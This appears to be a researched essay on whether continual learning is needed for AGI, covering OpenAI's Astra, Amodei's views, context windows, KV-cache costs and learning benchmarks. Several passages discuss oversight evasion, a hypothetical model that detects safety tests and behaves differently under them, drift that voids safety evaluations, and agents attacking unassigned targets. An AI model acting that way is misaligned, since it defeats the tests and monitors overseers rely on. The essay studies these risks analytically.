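The AGI Society published its objection a week after the launch, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Huang had by then declared that "AGI has arrived", and the society wrote that neither he nor Brockman had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". It reviewed tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Some of the abilities these proposals cover had never been tested directly on Astra. Astra had done very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but the organisation that runs that benchmark warns against treating a top score as proof of AGI.

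The society also warned against giving one model credit for another's work. Days after the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. Claims about learning need the same care. If using a scratchpad counts as learning, the learner is the model together with its notes and the software that manages them, and anyone claiming AGI should specify which of these the claim covers.

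The society acknowledges that there is no generally accepted test, but Brockman could have used one of OpenAI's definitions. Franzen quotes the company's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin gives another version, systems that are generally smarter than humans. Neither mentions learning, but the charter's definition probably requires a good deal of it, because so much paid work depends on what people learn on the job. To test Astra against that definition, someone would have to compare it with workers across a wide sample of occupations, over months as well as hours, and Brockman pointed to no such comparison.

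His own standard from April is easier to check. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. That score is hard to reconcile with "almost any" task on a computer, though the benchmark may be harder than ordinary office work. OpenAI's other figures were uneven, as Brockman had predicted. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

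Other researchers disagreed with Brockman in opposite directions. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies adopted the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. Models that train on much of the internet are nowhere near that level of sample efficiency.

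### What happened to the missing piece?

OpenAI might have supplied what Altman said was missing, decided that it was unnecessary, or stopped counting it as part of AGI.

There is little sign that OpenAI supplied the missing piece in the sense Altman's words suggest. Fried's report on the launch covers a legal contract, a circuit board, a tax return and a result about prime numbers, but mentions no ability to keep learning after release. OpenAI would surely have announced such an ability, since Altman had called its absence a big gap a year earlier. The company did add ways for its products to remember, which count as progress on Brockman's broader view of learning.

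Brockman's interview supports only a limited version of the claim that continual learning is unnecessary. He dismissed the idea that learning must change the weights, but he still expects a real AI to learn from its user and adapt. That is a looser requirement than Altman's, because an assistant can adapt to one person without learning from everything it encounters.

There is a stronger case that Brockman dropped learning from his definition of AGI than that OpenAI did. The definition in OpenAI's charter never included learning, so the company had nothing to remove. Altman added it as his personal view in August 2025. Brockman left it out of his own standard in April 2026 and brought it back in September only when an interviewer asked.

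Altman's current view is harder to establish. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that cites the *Guardian*, reports that days before the launch he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term". If he thinks that, he may no longer see any point in listing what AGI requires. He does not appear to have said that OpenAI has found the missing piece, or that he was wrong to ask for it. Most likely, OpenAI's leaders settled for a system that adapts through notes and context, which is less than he had described, and found it useful enough to stop treating what it lacks as an obstacle. But Altman has not confirmed this, and his statements fit other explanations.

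If the blog post quotes Altman correctly, he and Brockman clearly disagreed about the word "AGI" that week, but that doesn't show they disagreed about learning. Jerry Tworek differed more sharply. He concluded that AGI does require continual learning, but he made that case publicly after leaving the company.

OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. At the Astra briefing, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it would have to get better at monitoring, perhaps by extending its checks on the model's written reasoning or by looking at activity inside the network. Brockman's "details" matter more than he allowed, because where a system keeps its memories affects how hard it is to monitor. A person can open a scratchpad, read what the model has concluded about its job and delete a line that looks wrong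 or dangerous, but nobody can read and edit soft tokens or altered weights that way.

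## Close to solved, and perhaps not needed: Amodei and Anthropic

People at Anthropic have said that researchers will solve continual learning soon. They have also said that AI can transform the economy, and perhaps equal the best human minds, even if researchers don't solve it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made both claims in a single answer in July 2025 and repeated them in February 2026. That same month, he suggested that AI might be safer without continual learning.

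### "Not as difficult as it seems"

Amodei made his best-known remark on the subject on Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast*. The episode premiered on 30 July 2025, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), although Transformer dates the remark to August. In the episode, Kantrowitz read out a complaint from Patel, who had been a guest a couple of weeks earlier, that users are stuck with whatever abilities a model has "out of the box".

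Amodei answered that there was "maybe some evidence" that this problem, too, was "not as difficult as it seems". He did not say what the evidence was. Transformer quotes him without the "maybe", which makes him sound surer than he was. So does *Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey of AI safety researchers that also collects public forecasts.

He argued mainly from precedent. He said that two years earlier, people in the field had seen reasoning as a fundamental obstacle, and that RL overcame it once models could write down their working. He expected more scale and "a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve continual learning too. He also sketched a possible method with two loops. In the inner loop, a model learns during one episode, such as a conversation or a task, and uses what it learned until the episode ends. In the outer loop, the model learns across many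 episodes, which he presented as a way of updating the weights.

The success of RL on reasoning is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. RL worked so well there because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem and a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times. An accountant's assistant gets one explanation of "NR" and perhaps a few corrections a week, so an outer loop for office work has to learn much more from each piece of feedback.

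Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would "probably" be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. He was one of several guests who gave forecasts for the coming year on the podcast No Priors. According to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, he also expected home robots to have their first trials and other office workers to go through what software engineers had just experienced. The quoted remark does not define "satisfying", so people could easily disagree about whether he was right.

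Amodei's next forecast gives little support to the online speculation, described by Transformer, that Anthropic's staff knew something the rest of the field didn't. In February 2026 he told Patel there was "a good chance" of solving the problem within "the next year or two", which could mean as late as February 2028. If Anthropic had been close to finishing a method in December, he would probably have given a shorter range.

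Safety researchers were more doubtful. In the survey, five of the seven who answered gave less than even odds that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. One of them gave 40%, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes that weren't widely used because of cost, reliability or security. Amodei was forecasting a solution, which could come well before wide use, so he and the respondents may disagree less than it appears. The survey is also tiny, and its organisers call it low-effort.

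### Why the geniuses might not need it

Amodei avoids the term "AGI", which he told Kantrowitz sounds like marketing, so he doesn't ask, as Hassabis does, whether a general intelligence must by definition be able to learn. His goal is a "country of geniuses in a data center". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes his definition from an earlier essay. The AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could use a computer as a remote worker does, and could spend hours, days or weeks on a task without help. Millions of copies would run at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. The definition doesn't require an AI to remember one task when it starts the next.

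In July 2025 Amodei asked Kantrowitz to imagine a Nobel-winning biologist who could not read new textbooks or absorb anything new. One such person would be limited, but he thought 10 million of them would still make many breakthroughs. If they could not absorb one another's results, though, they would have trouble building on them, and many would repeat experiments others had already done. The comparison works better if each can look up what the others found, as a model can by reading it into its context window.

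He made the argument at greater length in February 2026, in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He starts from the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. In it he argued that what matters is mostly the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a goal that a model can keep getting better at, and that clever techniques matter little.

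He then argues that broad training produces general ability. OpenAI's GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and its improvement there did not carry over well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a wide sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression. Amodei thinks the same is happening with RL as training broadens from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

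Amodei answered Patel's argument about what labs spend on RL environments by saying that Anthropic wanted enough variety in them for the model to generalise. He said it did not mean to teach every skill this way, just as pretraining does not cover every possible sentence.

His analogy may not hold completely. The web already contained text of nearly every kind, whereas somebody has to build each RL environment, and much work fails Patel's "grindable" test. Amodei had a similar doubt about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was less sure about these, although he said that skills were already carrying over to them from tasks with checkable answers.

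Amodei called it "a genuine puzzle" that models train on trillions of words and people do not, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. A newborn's brain already has structure that evolution shaped, while a model starts from random weights. He therefore placed pretraining and RL somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between what a person learns over years and what a person learns on the spot.

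That means a model would have to learn most of a job within its context window. Amodei compared in-context learning to what people learn on the job, though he thought it somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He pointed out that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. At 250 words a minute, that is about 67 hours, or eight full working days. But reading is an unusually compact form of experience, and Hassabis noted that live video fills a window far faster. How much of a job fits into the window therefore depends heavily on whether the model reads about the work or watches it.

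For anything longer, he would make the context window bigger, which he insisted is "an engineering and inference problem" that needs no new research. Developers have to train models on long contexts and then find room on their chips for the KV cache. Patel objected that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that people found models got worse when the window was full. Amodei replied that this decline can happen when a lab trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with long ones.

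He admitted that the engineering had become too detailed for him to follow, so he was presumably relying on colleagues. In July he had told Kantrowitz that nothing prevented a window of 100 million words "today", which he said was roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Six months later the longest windows on the market were about a hundredth of that size. Even an engineering problem can go unsolved for years if the solution is too expensive. Measurements of how well models use their existing windows are also relevant.

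Amodei was more cautious in his conclusion than in the steps leading to it. He said broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, and he expected them to get at least a large part of the way. He was more confident that existing methods could bring in trillions of dollars in revenue without continual learning, and he thought the effects on national security and safety that worried him might not require it either.

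*When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from mid-2026, goes further and predicts major changes in the world even if models never improve again. It gives the example of Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks. This is good evidence for Amodei's claim about economic effects, but it has little bearing on the more ambitious claim that models without continual learning could match the best people in most fields.

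### The codebase and the new employee

Patel pressed Amodei with the example of his own video editor, who after six months understands the audience and Patel's taste. Amodei thought the country of geniuses could do the editor's job. An AI would go through Patel's past interviews, the edit history and the reactions on Twitter, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Amodei saw computer use as the obstacle, and recalled that scores on the OSWorld benchmark had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in a year and a quarter.

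Patel replied that this would not help with his text-only tasks, where the problem was that he had no way to help the models improve.

Amodei then said that nobody cites the lack of on-the-job learning as what stops coding agents from doing a whole job. He said some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code themselves, and that the model's lack of a year's experience at the company was not among the main complaints he heard.

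Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage because the codebase (all of a program's code) serves as an external memory. He wondered how many other jobs have such a memory, and suggested that this was why AI had advanced so fast in programming.

Amodei took this as support for his own view. If the codebase holds what a new employee needs to know, a model that reads it has learned in minutes what takes a person six months. "The model just did it in the context," he said.

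He was right that some of what people call experience is just time spent reading, and that an AI doesn't need six months to learn written material it can absorb in an afternoon. But this doesn't answer Patel's question about other jobs. Patel's point was that in most jobs, much of the knowledge isn't written down.

There are probably more such jobs than Patel implied, but fewer than Amodei's argument requires. Offices produce emails, meeting recordings and old versions of documents, and an AI can search all of them. The policy writer Dean Ball gave an example in February 2026, reprinted in *Perspectives on continual learning*. When he starts a complex project, Claude Opus 4.6 looks through his earlier ones, and it may mention that a tool caused trouble two months ago because the data needed an extra preparation step. Ball found it hard to see why this is not a kind of on-the-job learning.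 The accountant's assistant might find out what "NR" means from an old email. It would have more trouble learning that everyone at the firm distrusts a client's books if nobody had ever written that down.

Even a codebase leaves things out. It contains what the programmers decided, but often not what they tried first and abandoned.

Patel said he didn't know what to make of Amodei's reply and cited a study of experienced developers working on software they knew well. The developers felt that AI tools had made them faster, but by Patel's account they got about 20% less done. He meant this as a warning about relying on impressions. The study may also be relevant to learning, because the developers had years of familiarity with the code and the tools had none.

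Amodei said that inside Anthropic the benefit was "really unambiguous". He estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by 15 to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. In June 2026 he put the gain at 20 to 30%, up from 10 to 15% a year before, according to the summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The two sets of estimates are inconsistent, since together they imply that the gain fell by half or more during the summer of 2025, so they are best read as rough impressions of a trend.

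*When AI builds itself* gives firmer evidence. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks had reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. These gains came from successive models, so in programming at least, a lab can make a great deal of progress by replacing its models often.

The same essay reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. It describes how Anthropic's own staff acquire that judgement. New employees fix a broken button, more experienced ones investigate why a network slows down under load, and the most senior decide what a team should build next. People therefore seem to develop the ability Claude most lacks over years in the job.

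Replacement models may supply that too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed a wrong lead, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Its best model of November 2025 gave a better answer than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The test favours the models, because it uses only cases where a person went wrong, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. Anthropic considers it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement, which is more cautious than what Amodei told Patel.

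### How the two claims fit together

Continual learning could arrive soon and still be unnecessary, but Amodei uses the term loosely. When he told Patel that Anthropic might solve continual learning, the one idea he described was making the context longer. He also counted in-context learning among the existing methods that may make continual learning unnecessary. If Anthropic releases a model with a context window of 100 million words, he could say either that the company has solved continual learning or that it never needed to.

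Anyone who thinks learning means changing the weights would accept only the second description. On that view, his forecast of a solution depends on ideas he declined to discuss. The outer loop he described in July suggests that those ideas include changing the weights.

The combination also makes Amodei hard to prove wrong. He would clearly be wrong only if continual learning did not arrive by early 2028 and models could not do whole jobs without it.

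Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI if each had worked for him for six months. The question avoids the problem of definitions, because it doesn't matter whether the AI uses new weights, a huge context window or very good notes. Amodei gave about even odds that this would happen in one to two years, or perhaps one to three, which means 2027 to 2029. Patel himself gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any office job this well by 2032.

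Amodei's position on continual learning changed little between July 2025 and February 2026. He added a date for solving it and explained more fully why AI might not need it. His February comments on safety were a larger addition.

### Leaving it out on purpose

The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Amodei for a piece that New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) dates to 12 February 2026. Douthat asked how reliably millions of AI agents would keep the values their developers had given them, especially once they learned more continuously.

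Amodei said that for now the agents do not learn continuously and every copy has the same fixed weights. This has made alignment easier, he said, because it is like dealing with the same person in a million situations. He said continual learning would bring "all these new alignment problems". He was sceptical that it is needed, but said nobody knows yet. He said "maybe there's a world" where people make AI safe by not having it learn continually. He was very sceptical of international agreements to avoid one path of development, but thought one was at least not "dead on arrival".

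*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* notes that alignment hardly came up in the interview. Patel's audience therefore heard that Anthropic was working on continual learning, but not the suggestion Amodei made to Douthat that it might be wiser to do without it. The two statements are compatible, since a company can study a technique before deciding whether to release it. But Amodei did not say that Anthropic would hold back a working method.

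His safety idea depends on continual learning being unnecessary. If models that learn on the job are far more useful, a lab that doesn't offer them will lose customers to labs that do, and few governments would sign a treaty against continual learning. A treaty would also have to define where ordinary retraining ends and continual learning begins. It would need to allow updates as frequent as Cursor's, forbid them, or set a minimum interval between versions.

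Fixed weights also give less protection than Amodei's comparison with "the same person" implies. If a very long context window can substitute for six months on the job, a model with six months of context will behave differently from the model the developer tested, even though the weights are identical. One safety researcher in the survey suspected that continual learning was already closer than people imagine, because the agents that labs use internally may share a lot through codebases and written skill files.

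The important difference is that people can undo what is in the context. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that someone can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Amodei's preferred approach keeps that advantage as long as someone can read through the context, which would be hard at 100 million words.

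### Tests that expire

At Davos in January 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that all the safety tests done before release "may not be valid anymore" if a model keeps learning. The warning is often attributed to Yejin Choi, including by Transformer, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) shows that Bengio said it, on a panel with Choi. Choi works on models that learn during use and was speaking in favour of them. Transformer joins Bengio's warning to her remark that it is "almost a sin" to mix training and testing. She was referring to a rule that students of machine learning are taught, and went on to say that human intelligence does not follow it, since a baby is in "deployment mode" from the day it is born.

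Choi thought the dangers were real in theory but far off. She hoped that developers could teach a model human norms and values from the start, so that everything it learned later would rest on them. Bengio asked what would stop such a model from optimising for something slightly different from what people want. Choi answered that people never pursue a single reward all their lives, and that AI should likewise weigh competing values and ask when it is unsure. Her answer did not include a way to build such a model.

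The Oxford group illustrates Bengio's warning with an imagined coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests by refusing to write malware. After release, its weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software weaknesses with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting those weaknesses. Other users push back when it refuses a request, and because most of them are honest professionals, it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it sees one. After six months the original test results no longer apply to the model, although nobody has attacked it.

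CodeBot's loss of caution is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which new skills overwrite safety training.

Stephanie Chan's slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?* show that milder versions of this have already happened. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training. One person turned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages.

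Chan explains why the usual safeguards would fail. Developers align a model with large rounds of RL, and before release they test it at length and publish the results in a document called a model card. The alignment and the testing both depend on the model staying as it is, and both cost too much to keep repeating. Cheaper tests could run constantly, but a model that learns from everything it does would also learn from the tests, and might get better at passing them without getting safer.

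How serious this is depends on how many models there are and how often they change. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, or that half the world's adults have assistants that keep learning about their lives. Retesting one model each month might be manageable, but testing billions of different ones would not be, at least with today's methods.

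Some methods would still work. A separate classifier can watch a model's output while people use it, and a small probe that reads the activity inside the network can do nearly as well for much less money. Even when testers no longer know the right answers, they can check whether a model is consistent. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan says that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

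The Oxford group proposes limits on how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, new tests if it exceeds them, and detailed logs of what it has learned. It would also like developers to separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. In August 2026, Patel suggested that regulators inspect AI companies monthly or quarterly, because the moment between training and release would no longer matter much. He also worried that users could plant malicious habits in a model that pools what it learns from everyone.

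There is also a safety case for continual learning. Researchers in the survey suggested that it could let developers correct small faults in a model's values more easily, and that the model might understand human values better over time. All of them still expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through training. They were divided on whether learning agents would drift from their original goals. Eight of nine expected such agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to significantly change the goals of the first very powerful agents.

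Chan thinks a good enough solution to forgetting could also solve much of the alignment problem. People revise everyday beliefs easily and basic values slowly, and a model might learn to do the same. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of a related idea, that a model that uses its context to work out what task it is doing could change only the weights that matter for that task. If this works at scale, the in-context learning that Amodei hopes will make weight changes unnecessary could make them safer.

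### A speed limit for new models

Later in 2026, Amodei publicly warned about AI that helps to build its successors. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared in September. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls the essay a real reversal, since he had considered the 2023 call for a pause premature. He said he changed his mind because recursive self-improvement was under way across the industry, including at Anthropic, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

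On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A waiting period like this needs a date on which a new model is finished. A model that learned from its work every day would have no such date. If its work included AI research, it could get better at that research during the 14 days. Anthropic would then have to limit how fast the model learned, or keep it away from research altogether. If Amodei's forecast from February is right, the company may face that choice by early 2028.

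## Can a long context window stand in for learning?

Amodei thinks a model may be able to learn most of a job inside its context window, and Patel thinks it can't. They disagree partly about quantities, so it helps to estimate how much material a job produces.

### Six months of work in tokens

Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, works 1,040 hours in six months. The number of tokens depends heavily on what the AI has to take in. If it needs only the text that an accountant reads closely or writes, and that comes to 10,000 words a day, then 130 working days produce about 1.7 million tokens, at about one and a third tokens per English word. A person who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute, would read 21 million tokens. Video takes far more tokens. Patel puts it at about a million an hour, and Hassabis's figure of a million every 20 minutes is three times as high.

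| What the AI takes in over six months | Tokens | Windows of one million tokens | KV cache at 320 KB per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text handled closely, 10,000 words a day | 1.7 million | about 2 | 0.55 TB |
| Non-stop reading | 21 million | 21 | 6.7 TB |
| Video at Patel's rate | 1.04 billion | 1,040 | 333 TB |
| Video at Hassabis's rate | 3.1 billion | 3,120 | 1,000 TB |

The best models still typically have a context window of one million tokens. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a window of that size, according to CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*.

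The last column uses Patel's figure for Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The model has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values for every token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. The total is 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB, per token.

At that rate, the cache for six months of non-stop reading would be 48 times the size of the model's weights and would fill the memory of 83 Nvidia H100 chips to serve one user. The text itself would take up only about 80 MB, less than many phone apps. Six months of work is therefore easy to store, but expensive to keep ready for the model to use all at once.

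### What the cache holds and how to shrink it

Patel compares the cache with what the same model keeps from training. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion 16-bit weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 0.075 bits per token. The cache uses about 2.6 million bits per token, 35 million times as much. He uses this difference to explain why a model can learn from a few examples in context but needs enormous amounts of data in training, and why learning in context uses so much memory.

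The comparison does show that the two kinds of memory work differently. The weights have room only for what many examples have in common and some details that come up often, whereas the cache keeps a bulky record of every token. But the ratio measures storage, not knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits of new information. The rest of the 2.6 million bits are the model's representation of that token in context, which it could recompute from the text. The 0.075 bits is also only an average, since a fact that appears in thousands of documents can leave a clear trace in the weights, while a sentence that appears once may leave none.

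Patel suspects that a detailed record might make a model worse at seeing the big picture. He compares models to people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors. The ratio doesn't show this effect either, and a model can also write down what matters and work from that.

Developers can shrink the cache in several ways. Llama 3 70B already lets eight queries share each key and value, and without this its cache would be eight times larger. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the cache to a quarter, with some loss of precision. Patel mentions two other methods. In sparse attention, the model uses only some of the stored tokens, which saves computation but not necessarily memory. Cache compaction replaces a large set of keys and values with a smaller set that works nearly as well. *What are the real problems of continual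 learning?* adds that developers can sometimes join compressed caches from separate bodies of text, so a model could in principle collect them from job to job.

If 4-bit storage and tenfold compaction worked well together, the reader's 6.7 TB would shrink to about 170 GB, slightly more than the model's weights. The smaller video record would still take more than 8 TB. So Amodei is probably right that six months of context is an engineering problem for a job done in text, though an expensive one. Patel's objection is much stronger for an assistant that watches everything its user does, or that stays in the job for decades.

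### The case that context is enough

An assistant may not need six months of material in its context window if it can find what it needs when it needs it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it searched Dean Ball's earlier projects. Ball wrote in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 had persuaded him that in-context learning could compensate for the lack of continual learning more than he had realised. He thought this required no breakthrough or change to the architecture.

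Mowshowitz made a bolder claim that month about Patel's video editor. He would bet that Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks in the job if someone gave it as much attention over six months as a new editor gets, and spent a similar amount of time training its editing skills. It would need a lot of notes and, for now, continual supervision. Programmers can use their codebase as notes, and he thought people in other jobs could start writing more down.

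The researcher Daniel Paleka summarized the approach as using a long context, writing all useful feedback into one standing file of instructions, and turning any section of that file that gets too long into a separate written skill.

Lambert had argued along these lines in August 2025. He thought language models would "of course" learn continually, though not in the way people do. Reasoning models had become much better at using their context, and he expected companies to supply far more of it. With good retrieval, he wrote, such systems "will look indistinguishable from continual learning". ChatGPT's memory had already become far better for him, and he expected it to start to seem magical with the models of the next 18 months (to February 2027).

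Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, gave a more technical reason in February 2026. The KV cache makes a model behave as if its weights had changed, and in simple cases one attention layer does roughly what one step of training would do. He thought companies might gain little from true continual learning as long as they kept releasing smarter models every few months. He expected anyone who pursued it to turn the cache into a small change to the weights, so the next session could start with an empty window.

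These accounts deserve some weight because Ball was describing real work. But his example comes from programming, where most of what happened is recorded, and none of the others measured anything. The release of new models also makes such accounts hard to judge. Mowshowitz joked that by the time anyone had finished training Opus 4.6 as an editor, they would be using Opus 5.1. If an assistant is better in August than it was in February, its notes may have helped, or the company may have released a better model.

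### How well models use a full window

The quality of a model's work still drops as its context window fills up, though less than it used to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, includes results on GraphWalks. This test fills the window with a long list of connections between points in a network, then asks the model to trace routes through it, which requires combining details from all over the text. According to Agentpedia's report of the system card's scores, Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens to 79.4 with a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

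The newer model therefore lost about 12 points, compared with 18 for the older one. GraphWalks is also more demanding than most office work, which rarely requires exact use of every line. But a million tokens would hold only a little over half of the accountant's text, even by the smallest estimate above, and a model that missed one email in twenty would be unreliable.

A model that searches for information instead of reading everything can fail to search when it needs to. In an example from Anthropic, Claude risked disrupting a meeting because it had not checked its memory, which contained a solution.

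Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has models play the opening of a game's campaign ten times in a row. When the conversation reaches a set length, the software compacts it, and the model must then rely on its own notes for specific information. Epoch found that raising this limit above 250,000 tokens significantly helped only the Claude Fable models. The other models' notes may have been good enough, or those models may have been unable to use a longer history. In either case, a bigger window alone would not have made them better learners.

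### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something unfamiliar within a single task. The system plays small interactive games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Models did very badly at this in the first half of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

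An agent plays a game through many separate requests to the model, and part of the trouble was that the official test software did not preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company kept that reasoning and turned on compaction for long conversations. The model also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

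GPT-6 Astra then did very well under both conditions, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. With the standard software, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7% for $26,000. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The second run was probably cheaper because the model did not have to redo its earlier reasoning.

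This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's view of in-context learning. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it learned these games from less experience than most people needed. ARC Prize also found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. Patel suspects that a detailed record may hinder this kind of abstraction.

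But this is not yet learning across tasks. The preserved reasoning helps Astra finish the game it is playing, but the scores don't show whether playing 99 games improves the hundredth. The equivalent in the accountant's office would be working out what "NR" means by Monday afternoon, without anyone checking whether it is still known on Tuesday. A game also gives prompt feedback and ends fairly soon, while an accountant may not discover a mistake until the end of the year.

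The gap between the two scores also suggests that a model's notes can leave out information it needs. Astra wrote its own notes and still did much worse with them than with its full reasoning, although compaction may explain some of the difference. Notes are usually all that survives between sessions. A company could also save the reasoning, but it would take up more and more space, and people might not be able to read it. ARC Prize describes the preserved state as "opaque".

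### Tests that give tasks in sequence

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats learning after release as a separate problem. "Continual learning post-deployment" is one of its eight indicators of progress against current limitations that AI may have to overcome before AGI. An October 2025 essay, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, the only broad ability on which both scored zero. It predicted that fixing this would take a breakthrough, but perhaps only one about as big as the first reasoning model.

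A score of zero for both models shows little about how close either one came. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides a finer measure. It has six tasks, each a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems. The tasks are fixing faults in one codebase, mapping radio signals, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, forecasting furniture sales, and playing poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that the system can discover only by working through the problems. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

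In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon reviews with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, so some of what the system has learned is now wrong.

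A clever model could do well at this without learning anything, so the researchers run each system twice. In one run it keeps its memory from problem to problem, and in the other they wipe the memory every time. The gain on a problem is the reward with memory minus the reward without it. They then divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without memory) ÷ (maximum reward − average without memory)

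If a system saves 20% of its queries without memory and 40% with it, its gain is 20 of the remaining 80 points, or 25%. This largely solves the problem with anecdotes like Ball's, because it compares the same model with and without memory.

Asawa and colleagues tested five models, released between December 2025 and April 2026, with several kinds of memory. The simplest kept the whole history in the context window. A notepad let the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracted memories and retrieved the ten most relevant, and ACE updated a "playbook" of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, each ran as one long conversation with automatic compaction.

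| Normalised gain | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | – | 9.4% | – |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | – | – | – |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% | – | – | – |
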